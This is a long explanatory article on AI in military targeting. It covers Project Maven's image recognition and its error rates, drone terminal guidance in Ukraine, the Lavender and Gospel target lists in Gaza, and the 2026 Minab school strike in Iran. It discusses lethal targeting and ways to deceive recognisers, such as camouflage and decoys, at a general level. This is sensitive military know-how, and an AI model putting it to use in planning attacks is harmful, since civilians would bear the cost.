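Armed forces have used AI that recognises objects in pictures in real attacks since at least 2019. The Pentagon began its best-known programme of this kind, Project Maven, in April 2017, because American drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, describes how five people would stare at a screen all day and still miss a lot. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that a startup built the first demonstration for $120,000. It put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. By the end of 2017, the software was in Somalia.

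### From pixels to labelled boxes

Engineers train a recogniser on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. One Maven program might need 10,000 such pictures, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book. For each picture, the program multiplies the colour values of the pixels by a set of weights, combines the results and repeats this through many layers. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The training software compares these boxes with the ones people drew and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Wiener's predictor also used weights fitted to past data, but it had 11, whereas a modern recogniser has millions.

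The score measures how strongly the pixels match patterns from the training pictures, not the chance that the label is right. It can be high for something that was never in those pictures. A program trained only on tanks, trucks and people has no label for a tractor, so it will either leave a tractor unmarked or mark it as one of the three. In Somalia, early Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses.

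An operator sees only the boxes that score above a threshold. Suppose that a hypothetical recogniser searches pictures that contain 100 tanks:

| Threshold | Tanks found | False detections | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 400 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5 | 91% |

Every row shows the same program at a different threshold. A low threshold suits an analyst who wants to miss nothing and has time to check each box. A weapon that attacks whatever is in the box needs a high threshold, even though it will then miss half the tanks.

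Early Maven software examined each video frame separately. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the boxes flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. If a program detects a person in 80% of frames, the box will disappear for about six frames in every second of ordinary video. Engineers can link detections from one frame to the next to keep the box steady, but this can also keep a false detection on screen. The team also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering the person with a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on their shoulder.

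### Snow, tyres and cardboard boxes

Maven's first training videos came mostly from dry, dusty places. In The Wire China, Manson says that when the military tried the software in the Philippines, it could hardly recognise anything against the largely green background. In Ukraine in 2022, it failed on objects in snow. It also could not tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so it was no use for assessing damage. These failures are examples of distribution shift. To fix them, the Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had their suppliers retrain the programs on them. Scores recovered, but retraining took time, which is a problem in the opening days of a war, when an army most wants to be fast.

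Weather can obscure a camera's view. The US Navy wants small drone boats that recognise Chinese warships, but some of these boats have only one camera, so a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Extra lenses would help with spray, but they would not stop an enemy who knows how recognition systems work from deceiving them.

Scharre's later book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which DARPA engineers spent six days training a system to detect people, with a squad of US Marines walking around in front of it. Eight Marines then tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed two Marines giggling under a box, but the program had learned what walking Marines looked like. In 2023, Russia laid car tyres on the wings of its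 parked bombers, and an American military technology officer later said that this makes it hard for many recognition programs to identify an aircraft.

Camouflage of this kind causes misses, while decoys cause false positives. Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and Russia fired expensive cruise missiles at them. The same confusion becomes deadly to civilians when a program mistakes a farm truck for an army truck because its training pictures did not prepare it for how similar the two can look.

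### How accurate Maven has been

The public figures for Maven come from different years, places and tests:

| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| First combat trials, late 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong |
| Afghanistan | About 70% success |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% |
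| Identifying a tank, reported in 2024 | About 60% for Maven, 84% for soldiers |
| The same task in snow | 30% for Maven |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten false detections per square kilometre |

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gave the first figure, a week into the trials, and Kraus gave the second. They may measure different things, which could explain why they seem to contradict each other. In the middle row of the hypothetical table, for example, the program finds 80% of the tanks, and 60% of its detections are wrong. An accuracy figure is of little use to a commander without a definition of accuracy, the threshold used and a description of the pictures.

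The comparison with soldiers, which York (2024) took from Bloomberg for an article in the Kyiv Independent, is more useful because the soldiers and the software did the same task. It is out of date, however, as recognition programs and the stocks of pictures used to train them have improved a great deal since then. Manson says that Maven's developers struggled at first to test their programs because nobody had measured how well people did the job. A Maven program can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, which officials demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want.

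At ten false detections per square kilometre, a search of an area 30 kilometres by 30 would produce 9,000 false detections. On their busiest day, American officers using Maven passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine. If they searched areas of that size, people or other data had to eliminate nearly everything the recogniser had marked.

The trade-off may still be worthwhile. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy, notes that such programs can search on a larger scale than people can, though not necessarily more accurately. Their speed can also protect civilians. Before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second.

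SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) goes further, arguing that the technology is mature and American institutions are failing to use it. SCSP is a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who also finances a maker of attack drones. The report bases this argument on two fairly narrow tasks, noticing changes in a familiar scene and monitoring known objects. The argument is plausible for those tasks because the program works on the same ground day after day, whereas the failures in the Philippines and Ukraine came from moving to new ground.

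One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's withdrawal from the project had not delayed AI for drone video. The claim is partly persuasive, because the Air Force's investigator found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, and recognition software might have marked the child. But the analysts had a clear view of the car and its driver for eight hours. They were wrong about who he was, and software that labelled him as a person would not have corrected that mistake.

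### The van at Barisha

The best-documented case of a Maven detection that led to deaths has the same difficulty. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) reconstructs the case from Manson's book and earlier reporting by the American broadcaster NPR. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was in a vehicle with two friends, on his way home from work at an olive press.

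Maven detected the vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

The recogniser correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of its accuracy would count this as a success. A person judged whether the men inside were a threat, apparently within a short time and in the middle of a raid. Without the detection, the men might have driven past unnoticed. Better detection reduces civilian deaths only if the people who decide what a detected object means can keep up with the detections.

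### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The same investigation looked for a wider effect in Somalia, where the United States was attacking the armed group al-Shabaab. Maven reached Baledogle air base there in December 2017. Manson says that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would not ruffle many feathers, and because someone on the team knew a commander. Airwars had counted alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival:

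| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The deaths per strike, calculated from the first two rows, show that most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so more frequent strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and deadlier strikes for the other 19. The change from one in seven to one in five (roughly 9 strikes out of 64 and a little over 30 out of 153) could also be due to chance. A gap of that size would appear perhaps one time in four or five even if the real risk had stayed the same.

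A system meant to find more targets faster would be expected to increase strikes, but so would looser rules, and the rules had just changed. President Donald Trump had reportedly declared parts of the country "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, then in charge of American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for choosing targets had changed dramatically. The administration also let less senior commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

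The dates make it hard to separate these causes. The rules were loosened nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some of their effect. The "after" period includes time when the software was not in use, because the operators at Baledogle found it useless and disconnected it until a contractor came to work alongside them. A month-by-month count of strikes would help. If strikes rose in the spring of 2017 and then stayed high, the rules would be the likelier cause. If they rose again once the operators had started to rely on the software, that would suggest Maven contributed.

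Even that would be indirect evidence, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that a firm conclusion about AI's role is nearly impossible. The study is better evidence against the claim by Maven's supporters that AI spares civilians. If AI did spare civilians in Somalia, the effect was too small to outweigh other changes, though deaths might have risen even more without it.

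The counts of deaths are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American forces have killed between 91 and 167 civilians there over the whole campaign, based on local reports that Airwars judges credible. The military has confirmed five. Local reports can include fighters among the civilian dead, and a military that defines combatants loosely can undercount civilians. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, responded to the investigation by calling its technology critical to protecting civilians in war. It offered no figures, and it had not yet joined the project when the first software went to Somalia.

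### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A person ordered the attack in Barisha, but in a March 2021 report, the UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya suggested that a weapon there might have attacked without a person's order. They wrote that forces of the Tripoli government had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops the year before, using drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors, a camera and an explosive charge. They also wrote that the weapons needed no data link to an operator and had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

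The report does not establish the newspapers' claim that this was the first time a robot had hunted people by itself. "Remotely engaged" could mean that someone was steering. The experts described what the weapons were programmed to do, but did not explain how they knew which mode anyone had used or identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed without an operator's decision. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, though the company had advertised autonomous operation. A crashed drone looks the same whether a person or its software chose the target. Only its software records could show which, and nobody has published any.

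### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Automatic guidance is certainly in use in Ukraine. Both armies make millions of small explosive drones a year, and pilots steer most of them by live video. Jamming breaks the radio link, usually near the target, where the jammers are and the drone flies too low for a good signal. In 2024 the Christian Science Monitor cited a Ukrainian official who said that most units hit their targets only 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. The official blamed mainly jamming and predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80%.

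Terminal guidance takes over for the last part of the flight. Once the pilot finds a target on the video and locks on to it, software on the drone compares each new frame with the last, finds the patch that looks most like the target and steers to keep it in the centre. The drone no longer needs the radio link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video, intercepted by Russia, in which a Ukrainian drone keeps going after it loses its signal. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot recalls hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and says this would have been impossible without the guidance.

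According to Trench Art, Ukraine adopted AI guidance on a large scale for short-range drones in 2025 and for medium-range drones in 2026. Russia has similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that its developers say can strike by itself once an operator has selected the target.

Under the Pentagon directive's definition, a drone that only follows a target its pilot has picked is not an autonomous weapon. Its mistakes are also more limited in time and space than a Harpy's. A drone that locks on from 2 kilometres away at 100 kilometres an hour flies for 72 seconds, and in that time it can hit only something close to the target, such as a passing car of the same colour that the tracker jumps to. Without terminal guidance, a drone whose pilot loses the link may come down anywhere. Once the link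 is lost, however, the pilot can no longer call off a guided drone's attack if a civilian walks into view.

Hit rates don't measure whether the pilot chose the right target. If terminal guidance raises the hit rate from 40% to 80%, an army needs half as many drones to hit each target, but it also hits twice as many of the targets its pilots misidentify.

Some drones automate more than terminal guidance. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its long-range drones navigate without satellite positioning by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite pictures, then identify military equipment in live video during the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the American-designed Hornet, made by the company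 Schmidt finances, can apparently identify targets by itself, but that it is very hard to know how much of an attack the AI controls. The evidence about such drones is therefore weaker than that about terminal guidance, and much of it comes from people promoting a product or a war effort.

A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, describes the present state as "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and locking on rather than an independent killer robot. Developers have practical reasons to stop there. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so a program that recognises a T-72 perfectly still cannot identify which side is using it. A drone that searches for targets on its own may also attack a vehicle that is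 already wrecked. Soldiers are even harder to tell apart, and civilians live near the front. Livingstone reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that one Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

Jamming, however, creates a need for drones that can search for targets themselves, because terminal guidance is useless if the link fails before the pilot has seen the target. The United States expects this problem in a war over Taiwan, where drones could not trail the fibre-optic cables that many now use at the Ukrainian front to avoid jamming. It has been developing an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an armed jet ski called Whiplash that could find and attack ships unaided. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not yet succeeded on American drones of this kind, partly because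 the software arrived late and the drone makers preferred their own.

Officials told Manson that they would accept more errors at sea than on land, because a weapon that misses at sea hits water rather than the civilians it would hit in a city. The argument is sound if civilian ships have had time to leave and the attacker's own fleet is elsewhere. It also depends on people setting a boundary in advance and on the weapon starting to hunt only when they want it to. In one American test, a drone boat under tow accidentally switched to autonomous mode, capsized the boat towing it and turned towards the captain in the water.

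### How many tests would be enough

Poor accuracy is easy to measure. If a recogniser identifies 60% of tanks, 400 varied pictures are enough to measure that rate to within about five percentage points. It is much harder to show that a weapon almost never makes a terrible mistake, such as attacking a bus.

Suppose that a weapon fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

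(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 1,000 trials and no failures, this gives the limit of about 0.3% mentioned earlier. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one. This standard is not excessive, because an army that used four million such drones a year would still make 400 of these mistakes at that rate.

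The trials have to be independent, so 30,000 frames from less than 17 minutes of video of the same scene don't count as 30,000 trials. A program that misjudges a truck in one frame will misjudge it again in the next. A team that made 20 real flights a day would need more than four years to complete 30,000. Small drones are cheap enough that this might be affordable, and the war supplies far more flights than any test range. Ukrainian units already upload videos of successful strikes to earn points towards new equipment, but they have no incentive to submit their mistakes. After many strikes, nobody can inspect what the drone hit.

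The trials must also resemble real use. A rate measured in summer does not establish the rate in snow, and proving it separately for ten kinds of terrain and weather would take 300,000 trials. An enemy can still create conditions that the trials did not cover. The DARPA engineers could have run any number of error-free trials with walking Marines, and the results would not have shown whether the system could detect Marines hiding in a box.

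Retraining is a further problem because, strictly speaking, each new version of a model starts again with no clean trials. Engineers can run it on all the old pictures in an afternoon, but they cannot repeat 30,000 flights. The American imagery agency that runs part of Maven has begun to accredit recognition models against formal criteria, and had approved two by the time of MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, but each certificate applies to only one version. In Ukraine, Maven's suppliers had to retrain their models within days to make them work at all.

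## AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran, 2023 to 2026

Maven's early software drew boxes around objects in pictures, and an analyst could usually check its work by looking at the same picture. A list of targets is harder to check, because a photograph does not show whether a man belongs to an armed group, and often not who works in a building. Two Israeli decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel, reportedly helped produce such lists for the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, American commanders worked from target lists in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support platform for targeting and planning.

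### Lavender and Gospel

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said they used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the fighting of May 2021, he said, a new machine produced 100 a day, and they attacked half of them. The air force could run out of targets in earlier campaigns, but a system that supplies 100 a day removes that limit, regardless of its accuracy.

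In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, described Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers gave Lavender data about known members, and it looked for the same features in everyone else. These features can include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known fighter or often changing phones. Officers then chose a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a suspected fighter.

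Engineers using this method have examples of members but no reliable examples of non-members, because anyone not on the list of known members might be a secret member. They therefore cannot calculate the false-positive rate from their own data, and someone has to investigate a sample of the people the program has marked.

### The 37,000 names

The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks in, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% were linked to armed groups. The officers said the army then let them adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name.

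If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. That would be surprisingly accurate for a population of about 2.2 million, of whom very roughly 580,000 were adult men. To mark 33,300 members and only 3,700 others, Lavender would have had to wrongly flag no more than about 0.7% of the men who were not members. Extensive surveillance may have made that possible, but the analysts may also have defined membership broadly. One of the officers said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the officer did not consider fighters. If the analysts used the same broad definition, they would have counted a policeman on the list as correctly identified.

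The officers also said the army lowered the threshold when it wanted more targets. People who score just below the old threshold are more likely to be misidentified than people above it, so a sample taken before the change could not have measured the error rate after it.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters. This check would catch a woman listed because of misleading phone data, but not a man who shared a fighter's name or had been using a fighter's old phone. A slower review was feasible, at least in staff time. Spending 20 minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, or two 40-hour weeks for 154 analysts.

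The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The claim that it does not use AI in this way is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The officer described a machine-learning system that started from known Hamas members, found people who resembled them and ranked the results, but he also said that people made the decisions.

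In December 2024 The Washington Post quoted an Israeli intelligence official who said that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation from AI targeting systems. That contradicts the idea that Lavender chose targets by itself, but not the claim that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, since they could sign off in that time. Both accounts could be partly true, because written rules may have required an independent examination that officers with hundreds of names and a deadline did not carry out. The military could settle much of the argument by publishing how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

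### The deaths that commanders accepted

Even a list without errors would not have protected the people who lived with the fighters on it. According to +972, another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and the army often bombed him there. The officers said they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior fighter, and that for a few senior commanders the army had accepted more than 100 civilian deaths.

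A New York Times investigation in December 2024 supported much of this, but emphasized the army's rules more than its software. It reported that an order on October 7, 2023, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had sometimes been five and only rarely ten or more. The army often estimated how many civilians were in a building from phone use in the wider neighbourhood, and sometimes bombed hours after it had last located the target. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said it had followed the law.

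A hypothetical example separates the two causes of death. An army makes 1,000 strikes from a list in which 10% of the names are wrong, and each strike kills the listed person and five bystanders.

| | Strikes | Civilians wrongly marked | Bystanders killed | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with 10% errors, five bystanders per strike | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Perfect list, five bystanders per strike | 900 | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
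| List with 10% errors, one bystander per strike | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

In this example, perfect software would save 600 people, and a stricter rule would save 4,000. A permissive rule about junior fighters also becomes far deadlier when a program names thousands of them in a week. If an army needed days of work to identify each one, it would not identify many, and the rule would affect few strikes.

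Overall death counts cannot show how accurate Lavender was. In August 2025 The Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May, which was 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The army disputed the figures, and it had probably also killed fighters whose names it did not know. But even if the other 83% were all civilians, they would include bystanders and people killed in attacks unrelated to Lavender.

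### A school on a former naval base

In Iran, the disputed target was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. It stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects Iran's political system. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate school entrance by 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the dividing wall to 2015 and reports that Google Earth images from 2017 show an outdoor play area. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

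The school still had some ties to the neighbouring base, though these did not make it a lawful target. AP reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the IRGC and other state institutions, and that some pupils were children of officers at the base. Others were local children, many from the Baluch minority.

An American intelligence analyst recorded the change in a digital tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, but the tool had no link to the official database that officers use to develop targets. That database still listed the site as an IRGC facility.

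That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was supposed to replace it with a more automated system, MARS, but is years behind schedule. A new database might not have fixed the error by itself, because a record copied from the old one would be just as wrong. Every location has a number and an office responsible for keeping its record up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the office for Minab was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. If someone familiar with the process is unsure which office was responsible, each could easily have left the job to the other.

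Analysts had also given buildings a low priority, updating mobile and more threatening targets first, according to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which may move overnight, but the people inside a building can change completely while its coordinates stay the same.

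The New York Times reported in June 2026 that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. The pitch and the painted walls were visible in 2018, so images from early 2019 should have shown them. The age of the images therefore does not fully explain the mistake. Either the images were older than reported, or they were too poor to show such details, or nobody examined them with a school in mind.

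### The checks before the attack

American doctrine has an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone ordered vetting for Minab. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets might not have received an updated review.

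The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also removed about 90% of the roughly 200 Pentagon staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News notes that the command later refilled a handful of the posts. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, reports that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, which the rules did not require.

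The Pentagon keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and places of worship. Wes Bryant, who used to work at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date but that cuts stopped their work on updating it. Bryant has often criticised the administration, but other officials have described the same cuts.

The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, says the collapse of negotiations with Iran left only days to assess and approve the targets.

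### February 28, 2026

February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the school in Minab called parents to collect their children. The exact time of the attack on the school is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, but a surviving father whose two sons, aged seven and eight, were killed told The Washington Post that he had arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit.

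Bloomberg's sources said that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school compound, but AP could not confirm how many weapons struck the school building. The missiles did not stray from another target. Satellite images in TribLive show precise hits on the school and at least six IRGC buildings, and Bryant called them all "picture perfect". Only a few countries have Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel does.

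The reported death tolls differ by about 26. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) includes the count from Minab's prosecutor. Iranian state media's figure varies with the outlet that quotes it, and the highest version is in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) repeats another number, which Iranian officials gave to The New York Times.

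| Who counted | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren | Shalev |
| Amnesty International | 156, including 120 children | Straight Arrow News |
| Airwars | 157 identified people, including 123 children, and at most 168 | AP |
| Iranian state media | 168 | AP |
| Iranian authorities | At least 175 | Human Rights Watch |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |

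Airwars spent months matching names to public information, so its count of 157 deaths is the best-supported minimum. The figure of 182 may come from mistaking a total of 168 people for 168 children. Iran's government had an interest in a high number and turned 168 into a slogan, but that figure is only 11 above the number of people Airwars has identified.

### Maven in the Iran war

By 2026 Maven combined radar signals, satellite pictures, intercepted messages and other data in one display. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how a commander could pick a target on the screen and see which unit was best placed to attack it, with what weapon and from what direction. The system could also sort targets by type, rank them by importance and draw up a new list using damage reports. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude for part of this, but the Pentagon had begun to replace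 Claude after a dispute over limits on its use.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". No public evidence contradicts him about Minab, but his statement offers little reassurance, because the people who decided to strike the school there apparently believed it was a naval building.

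### Did AI choose the school?

The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Bloomberg reported that the Minab site was entered into Maven under its old label, and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day.

However, people had labelled the site as military years earlier, and nobody has shown that a program classified it that way independently. The preliminary inquiry found that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States had been preparing targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if this site had not already been on a list. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause.

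So the claim is wrong if it means that AI mistook a school for a base. It may be right in a narrower sense if Maven's ranking moved the site from a long list of possible targets to the short list for February 28. The ranking would then have affected when the site was struck, and perhaps whether it was struck at all. Otherwise, the strike might have come on a later day, when analysts would have had more time to look at the site. The Pentagon has not released Maven's records, which should include the site's rank and the reasons for it.

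### Did AI speed up an old mistake?

This claim has the best support. The wrong label was years old, and officials told Bloomberg that Maven reduced hours of work to minutes.

Attacking faster leaves less time to learn from the first mistake, even if the share of mistakes stays the same. If 1% of the records in a target database are dangerously out of date, an air force that attacks ten targets a day will hit its first wrong one after about ten days, and can then stop and recheck the others. An air force that attacks 1,000 on the first day will hit about ten wrong ones before anybody has looked at the damage. Scharre made much the same argument about autonomous weapons that share a fault, and it applies equally to people working from the same database.

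It is less clear how much of the speed came from AI. American forces fired about 500 cruise missiles at Iraq in one day in March 2003, before Maven existed, though they had had many months to prepare. In 2026 the administration decided the size and timing of the first attack. Without Maven, commanders would have had to choose fewer targets, wait longer or check each target even less, and only the first two would have made the school safer.

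Outdated data has also led to deadly strikes without any AI. Nearly everything that went wrong with the data for Minab had gone wrong 27 years earlier, on May 7, 1999, when an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the official American account, intelligence officers were looking for a Yugoslav arms agency and worked out its location wrongly from street addresses. Databases that should have prevented the attack still listed the embassy at an address it had left about three years before. An intelligence officer doubted the target and gave a warning, but the attack went ahead.

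### Did reliance on AI weaken the checks?

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. If the officials are right, these staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked. According to NDTV, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often expect more from them than the contracts provide for.

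Both sides can be right, because a program can work exactly as its contract describes and still lead people to skip a check they would otherwise have made. Palantir's answer addresses only whether the program works as described.

CNN's reporting complicates the claim that people trusted the software too much. Its sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings that some Iranian records needed rechecking, and that senior commanders set them aside for "expediency". People who trusted the software too much should have heeded those warnings. Perhaps the commanders saw them and the staff who worked in Maven did not, which would mean that the commanders trusted the software too little and the staff trusted it too much. Or the warnings may have been so common that they had become uninformative. CNN reported that much of the intelligence about the opening targets was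 more than ten years old, so an alert for old data could have appeared on a large part of the list.

Other causes could have weakened the checks just as much. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Lawfare argues that the problem was the Pentagon's flawed way of selecting targets, not the presence of AI. That explains the original error persuasively, but a way of selecting targets includes what people expect their software to do. The evidence that over-reliance contributed is credible, but it comes from anonymous officials and does not show whether a staff without Maven would have caught the mistake under the same deadline. Experiments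 on how people review a machine's advice can test the effect of over-reliance more directly.

### The investigations

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary review had pointed to an American missile. A general from outside Central Command led it and submitted the findings in April, according to Cohen. By late September 2026, the Pentagon had not published them. Officials told Bloomberg the work had been effectively complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than three weeks.

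Cohen also reports that by early July, commanders had not ordered the DIA's usual full review of the intelligence behind the attack. An American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources thought both could have gone ahead at once, and that leaders were worried about embarrassment. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with people involved in the strike, although these could have helped officers still attacking targets in Iran to avoid the same error.

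President Trump first suggested that Iran might have hit the school. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

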